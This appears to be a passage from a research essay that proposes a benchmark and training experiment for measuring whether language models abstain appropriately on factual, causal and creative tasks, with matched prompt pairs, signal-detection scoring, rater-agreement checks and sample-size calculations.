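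None of these studies tested whether models can recognise unidentifiable causal effects or missing facts in creative writing, such as the couple's story in the wedding toast. These problems seem different enough to need separate detection, but that is a guess based on the tasks themselves. If steering made a model withhold the toast, that would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since steering can also make a model withhold a greeting. It would be stronger evidence if, without any steering, a direction learned from reading questions gave a high score to the request for the toast and a low score to a request for a short story about an invented couple.

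## What would a test across the three families have to show?

A research group could use existing methods to test abstention on factual, causal and creative tasks with a single design, which would need a survey of existing models and a training experiment. The survey would give many models the same test in all three families, to show whether those that abstain best in one also do best in the others. The experiment would train copies of one model to abstain in one family, then test them in all three.

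The survey can show whether the rankings agree but not why, while the experiment can show cause and effect only for the models the researchers train.

### Writing matched pairs

Every item should be a pair of nearly identical prompts, one that the model should answer and one on which it should abstain. Liu and colleagues built AgentAbstain this way so that any difference in a model's behaviour within a pair would come from the one thing they changed. Pairs also limit how well a model can score by guessing. A model that ignores the prompt and answers with probability p gets both halves right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

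The reason for withholding should also be the same in every family. If the factual items tested gaps in a model's knowledge and the causal items tested gaps in the evidence, a difference between those two reasons would look like a difference between families. In the main test, each prompt should therefore supply its own material, and the unanswerable version should lack something essential. Here is one pair for each family:

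| Family | Answerable prompt | Change that makes it unanswerable | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The Tarn Lane footbridge opened in 1932. Edith Marsh, an engineer from Leeds, designed it. The town repaired it after a flood in 1951. Who designed the footbridge? | "designed it" becomes "painted it" | "repaired it" becomes "painted it" |
| Causal | A firm gave an AI writing tool to about half of its 4,000 salespeople. A coin toss decided who got it. Everyone who got the tool used it, and nobody else did. Over three months, salespeople with the tool closed 30% of their deals, and the others closed 20%. How much did the tool raise the share of deals closed? | "A coin toss" becomes "A manager" | "A coin toss" becomes "A lottery" |
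| Creative | Write a toast of about 100 words for my sister Ana's wedding. Tell the guests the true story of how she met her husband, Tom. My notes: Ana and Tom met in a Lisbon bookshop while sheltering from the rain. | In the notes, "met" becomes "got engaged" | The notes say "got engaged", but "the true story" becomes "a made-up story" |

The right replies to the answerable prompts are Edith Marsh, about 10 percentage points, and a toast that tells the bookshop story. For the unanswerable prompts, the model should say that the designer's name isn't in the text, that the manager may have given the tool to the best salespeople, and that the notes don't include how the couple met. It could also write the rest of the toast and leave a marked gap for the story of how they met.

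The harmless change shows whether a model is reacting to the missing information or to the edit itself. In the common-sense test by Luo and colleagues, which made items unanswerable by removing text, a simple measure of the model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable items with an AUROC of 0.905 as early as layer 11. Luo and colleagues thought this was too early for the model to have judged whether it had enough information, so the removal itself had probably left a trace. Replacing words instead of deleting them makes such a trace less likely. A model that still abstains after a harmless change is doing so for the wrong reason. For example, it may ask for facts before writing a story when it could invent them.

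The creative labels depend on what people expect to be true, so several people should read every creative prompt before the researchers test any model on it. The researchers should keep a pair only if nearly all the readers agree on which version calls for withholding.

### Making the families comparable

The answerable prompts should be equally difficult in all three families. A model is more likely to get a hard question wrong, so it may abstain even though the question is answerable. If the causal questions were harder, models would seem worse at judging when to abstain from them, even if they were only worse at answering them.

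To equate difficulty, the researchers could give the answerable prompts to a pilot group of models that have to answer, then choose items so that about 85% of the replies in each family are acceptable. They should leave the pilot models out of the main survey, because the selection might favour them. One family may still be harder than another for a particular model, so the researchers should also record how well each model in the survey does when it has to answer.

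Every prompt should end with the same instructions, for example:

*Do the task if the material supports it. If it doesn't, say what is missing. An acceptable reply earns 1 point, withholding earns 0, and a wrong or unsupported reply loses 1 point. End with "completed" or "withheld".*

Under this rule, a model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of giving an acceptable reply. In a second condition, a wrong reply would lose 3 points, which raises the required chance to 75%. The larger penalty should change a model's threshold but not its discrimination, so this condition checks whether the test measures the two separately. Many models don't adjust their answers to stated penalties, so the researchers may need a third condition that includes an instruction to be more cautious.

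Because wording affects abstention so much, the researchers should use several versions of the instructions and divide them evenly among the items in every family. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that the versions keep the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. A version that removes the option to abstain changes more than the wording, so it should be a separate condition.

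### Scoring the replies

For each model and family, the researchers should report discrimination (d′), the threshold (c), and the two rates used to calculate them, abstention recall and false abstention. More pairs make these figures more precise. If a model abstains on 70% of the unanswerable prompts and 10% of the answerable ones, d′ is 1.8, with a 95% interval of about ±0.4 for 100 pairs and ±0.2 for 400.

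Researchers should also compare risk (the error rate among the prompts a model answers) at equal coverage (the share of prompts it answers). They would have the model complete every prompt, ask it in a separate step how likely each reply is to be acceptable, and discard the half with the lowest ratings. Coverage of 50% is a natural choice because half the prompts are answerable.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for why risk differs between two versions of a model at the same coverage. At 50% coverage, it becomes:

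risk = 2 × (risk with no withholding) − (gain from better answers) − (share of withheld replies that would have been wrong)

Suppose a model replies to all 200 prompts in 100 pairs. Its replies to the 100 unanswerable prompts are all unsupported, and it gets 20 of the answerable ones wrong, so its risk is 120/200, or 60%. If it then withholds 100 replies, including 90 of those 120 errors, 30 of the remaining 100 replies are errors and its risk falls to 30%.

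Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to models trained to abstain and to their original versions. They used a separate measure of confidence to decide which of the original models' answers to withhold. At equal coverage, the original models had got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong in both groups, so the trained models had lower risk because they gave better answers.

Some researchers would prefer to measure self-monitoring with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ on the task gives the M-ratio, where 1 means the confidence ratings use all the available information. This measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it could complement the main scores but not replace them.

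The M-ratio also has known weaknesses. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on human data. Meta-d′ rose by about 2.5 standard deviations from the hardest tasks to the easiest. The M-ratio corrected for most of this but still fell by about 0.2. Its reliability between days was only 0.42, even with 400 trials a day. *Measuring metacognitive performance* likewise found that the M-ratio depends somewhat on task performance and has poor reliability between sessions.

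A model with fixed weights may be more stable than a person, but the researchers would have to check this. Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers, while a request for a wedding toast has countless possible answers. Even with only two-choice tasks, Servajean and Servajean ran at least 10,000 trials for each estimate.

### Grading creative replies

People should grade a sample of the replies in every family, because AI judges make mistakes that could look like differences between families. Li and colleagues checked an automatic detector of abstention on 100 replies, 33 of which most human annotators counted as abstentions. The detector caught 30 of the 33 but also flagged 13 of the other 67, mostly because it gave too much weight to hedged wording. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge disagreed with a human on 16 of 100 replies,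 and in 10 of those only the judge counted the reply as an abstention.

Errors like these can distort the results. Suppose a model's true recall is 70% and its true false abstention rate is 5%. With the detector error rates that Li and colleagues found, measured recall would be about 69% and measured false abstention about 23%, and d′ would fall from 2.2 to 1.2. If replies to causal questions contain more hedging than replies to factual ones, the detector could make models look worse at abstaining on causal questions even when they aren't.

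AI judges are also poor at deciding whether a creative reply is acceptable. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), human raters and an AI judge scored 100 stories by people and 100 by language models without knowing who had written each one. On a five-point scale, the human raters gave the two groups similar average scores for creativity, 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. The AI judge gave every AI story a 5. On the human stories, its scores for surprise had almost no correlation with the human raters' scores (0.01), and its highest correlation, for how detailed a story was, was only 0.31.

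People often disagree about creative quality too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the average correlation between three human raters was 0.39 for generated images, 0.28 for outreach messages and 0.23 for invented acronyms. A rubric should therefore ask about things that raters can point to in the text:

1. Does the reply present any detail about a real person or event as true when the request didn't supply it and it isn't public knowledge?
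2. Does the reply withhold all, part or none of the requested text because something is missing?
3. Does the text meet the stated requirements, such as its length, occasion and subject?

To check the judge in *AbstentionBench*, people graded 300 replies with the same three labels: full, partial and no abstention. If the researchers recorded partial abstention separately, they could count a toast with a marked gap as abstention or as no abstention and see whether their conclusions change.

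Three raters should grade each reply without knowing which model wrote it, and no rater should see both versions of a pair. Before the main test, the researchers should set a minimum level of agreement, such as a kappa of 0.7. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If agreement is too low in a pilot, the researchers can rewrite the rubric and try it on new replies. If it is too low in the main test, they should report that they couldn't measure creative abstention, rather than lower the minimum after seeing the results.

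Grading 20 replies from each of 100 models for each of the three task families would take 18,000 human ratings, with three raters for each of the 6,000 replies. AI judges could grade the rest, and researchers could use the human ratings to measure how often the judges err in each family and correct for it.

There should be more than one AI judge, because a judge may favour particular models. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adding more items can't remove this kind of error. With one judge and unlimited items, the highest possible reliability is:

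reliability = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + variance from judges favouring different models)

If the two variances are 3 and 2, the limit for one judge is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Averaging two judges' ratings halves the second variance and raises the limit to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The paper studied quality ratings from 0 to 5, and judges may agree more about whether a reply withholds something.

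The choice of judges also affects what the researchers can claim. In an example from *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, reliability rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the three judges are treated as the only ones of interest. The higher figure applies only to those judges, so researchers who want their conclusions to hold for other capable judges should report the lower one.

### Why the survey needs many models

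The survey has to estimate the correlation between models' scores in different families, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of models. If the observed correlation is 0.7, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Models | Interval for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

With only five models, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with almost any relationship between the families. Testing the same five models on thousands more questions would make each score more precise but would hardly narrow the confidence interval around the correlation.

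A survey of 100 models is feasible. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested just over 100 open models on each of two benchmarks and collected 568,900 replies. The abstention survey would need about twice as many replies, assuming 400 pairs per family, a harmless version of each pair, and three runs of every prompt. But those models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the survey should add the leading commercial models. It should also treat models built from the same base as related.

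The survey must also control for general capability. Suppose models' d′ scores on factual and causal items have a correlation of 0.7, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with a separate test of general capability. The correlation that remains after controlling for capability is:

(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.17

In this case, most of the apparent general capacity for abstention would come from some models being stronger overall.

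Each family should include at least four datasets of 100 pairs. If the only creative items were wedding toasts, the researchers couldn't tell whether a result applied to creative writing or just to toasts. The other creative datasets could contain birthday poems, obituaries and family histories. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly used several tasks in each domain that looked different but made similar demands, at two levels of difficulty.

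Having several datasets per family also lets us compare the correlations between families with those within them. If models' rankings on toasts and obituaries correlate at only 0.4, a correlation of 0.4 between toasts and causal questions is no evidence that creative writing and causal reasoning require separate capacities. But if the correlation within each family is 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 between them suggests that much of the ability is specific to a family.

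The datasets should vary in format as well. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* reports that, in people, the link between self-monitoring in one domain and another depends on the kind of task used to measure it. If all the factual and causal items had short answers and all the creative ones required long texts, a difference in format could look like a difference between families. Each family should therefore include both short and long replies. The creative items could include a two-line verse, for example, and the factual and causal items a page of explanation.

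The researchers could analyse the results by adapting the statistical model in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which gives each language model a separate ability score in each domain and allows items to differ in difficulty. They should also report an interval for each model-by-task interaction they discuss. Suppose model A's d′ is 0.6 higher than model B's on factual items and 0.3 lower on causal ones, an interaction of 0.9. With 100 pairs per family, the 95% interval is roughly 0.05 to 1.75, so the interaction could be close to zero. With 400 pairs per family, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.3. It would be wider if it also had to cover new datasets.

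*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing models item by item when they take the same test, because this cancels out differences in item difficulty. That is the best way to tell whether two models differ, but it can't show how abilities are related across models in general.

Repeated runs would show how much a model's decisions vary by chance, provided that each run generates a new reply. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of an earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

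### Training on one family and testing on all three

The training experiment should start with an open model with public training data, such as OLMo, so that researchers can check the data for examples of abstention. They should use a version that has not yet been trained to follow instructions, because instruction training often includes examples of declining.

Each copy of the model would train on 2,000 examples from one family, so that every copy gets the same amount of training. Of these, 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 would call for abstention, and the rest would be answerable. The steps need to be this large because a few examples can have a big effect. When Li and Gu trained a model on a single short prompt about an unclear situation, with no numbers in it, its overall accuracy on their test rose from 66.9% to 80.7%, averaged across five such prompts. One of the five was about what had caused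 something, a hint that causal examples might help on other tasks.

The researchers should also test each copy several times during training. In the smallest model that Li and Gu trained, accuracy peaked at 80.4% after four updates and fell to 73.1% after ten, so a single test at the end would have missed most of the gain.

With three families, four amounts of abstention training and five random seeds, the experiment needs 60 training runs for each starting model. That is a realistic number, since Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did 250 runs for *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained ten models on each of five sets of multiple-choice questions, five times for each combination, and tested every trained model on all five sets.

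Yax and colleagues trained the models to predict how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The results look like a shared core with local additions. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On less similar questions, they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one option over the others. Consistency is a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy, since a model that puts 95% of its probability on a wrong option is very consistent and almost always wrong. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects, but they learned to track accuracy later, and that didn't carry over.

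Abstention training could follow the same course. Ten examples might teach a model something that helps in every family, and the next 990 might help only in the family it trained on. Researchers would miss this if they tested the model only after all 1,000 examples. But Yax and colleagues measured predictions about factual questions and arithmetic, and their trained models could no longer answer the questions. The experiment proposed here would therefore have to train and test complete replies.

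Three additional groups of copies would help explain the results:

- **Shuffled abstentions.** These copies see 1,000 abstentions attached to the wrong prompts. They show how much of any change comes from seeing the words of an abstention more often.
- **Repeated examples.** These copies see the same 10 abstentions 100 times each. Comparing them with copies that saw 1,000 different ones separates the share of abstentions in training from their variety.
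- **Mixed families.** These copies see 1,000 abstentions divided equally among the three families. If unequal supervision density causes the differences between families, this training should shrink them.

The table below shows the results each hypothesis predicts, using invented numbers. Each number is the increase in d′ after training with 1,000 abstentions, compared with copies trained on none.

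| Hypothesis | Trained on | Tested on factual | Tested on causal | Tested on creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Factual | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | Causal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | Creative | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Separate capacities | Factual | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Causal | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| | Creative | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Shared core with task-specific parts | Factual | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
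| | Causal | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| | Creative | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Real results would be less tidy. Training on factual questions might help with causal ones more than training on causal questions helps with factual ones, just as training on science prepared models for maths better than maths prepared them for science. The tests within a family should use datasets that the copy didn't train on. Otherwise, a model that had memorised the style of the wedding toasts would seem to have learned when to abstain on creative tasks. If training doesn't raise d′ even within its own family, we can't conclude anything about transfer from the lack of improvement in the others.

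A threshold shift, by contrast, would change c but not d′. Suppose that after factual training, a copy's recall on creative prompts rises from 40% to 75% and its false abstention rate rises from 5% to 24%. Its d′ stays at 1.4, while c falls from about 0.9 to 0.

### Which result would support which conclusion?

The survey and the experiment could disagree. Models might rank similarly in all three families even though training in one family doesn't help in the others. This could happen if careful developers train their models to abstain on every kind of task. A model's factual score would then predict its creative score even though the two don't depend on a shared ability. It's also possible that training carries over well in the experiment but existing models rank differently from one family to another, because their developers used different mixtures of training.

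For the survey, the table assumes that the researchers have controlled for general capability and allowed for noise in the scores.

| Conclusion | Survey of existing models | Training in one family |
|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Rankings by d′ agree about as well between families as between datasets in the same family | d′ rises by similar amounts in all three families |
| Separate capacities | Rankings by d′ agree within families but hardly at all between them | d′ rises only in the trained family |
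| Shared core with task-specific parts | Rankings by d′ agree between families, but less than within them | d′ rises in all three families, and most in the trained one |
| Threshold shift only | A model's recall and false abstention rate are both higher in one family than in another, with the same d′ | Recall and false abstention both rise, with no change in d′ |
| No conclusion | Rankings disagree even between datasets in the same family, or raters don't reach the minimum agreement | d′ doesn't rise even in the trained family, and neither does recall |
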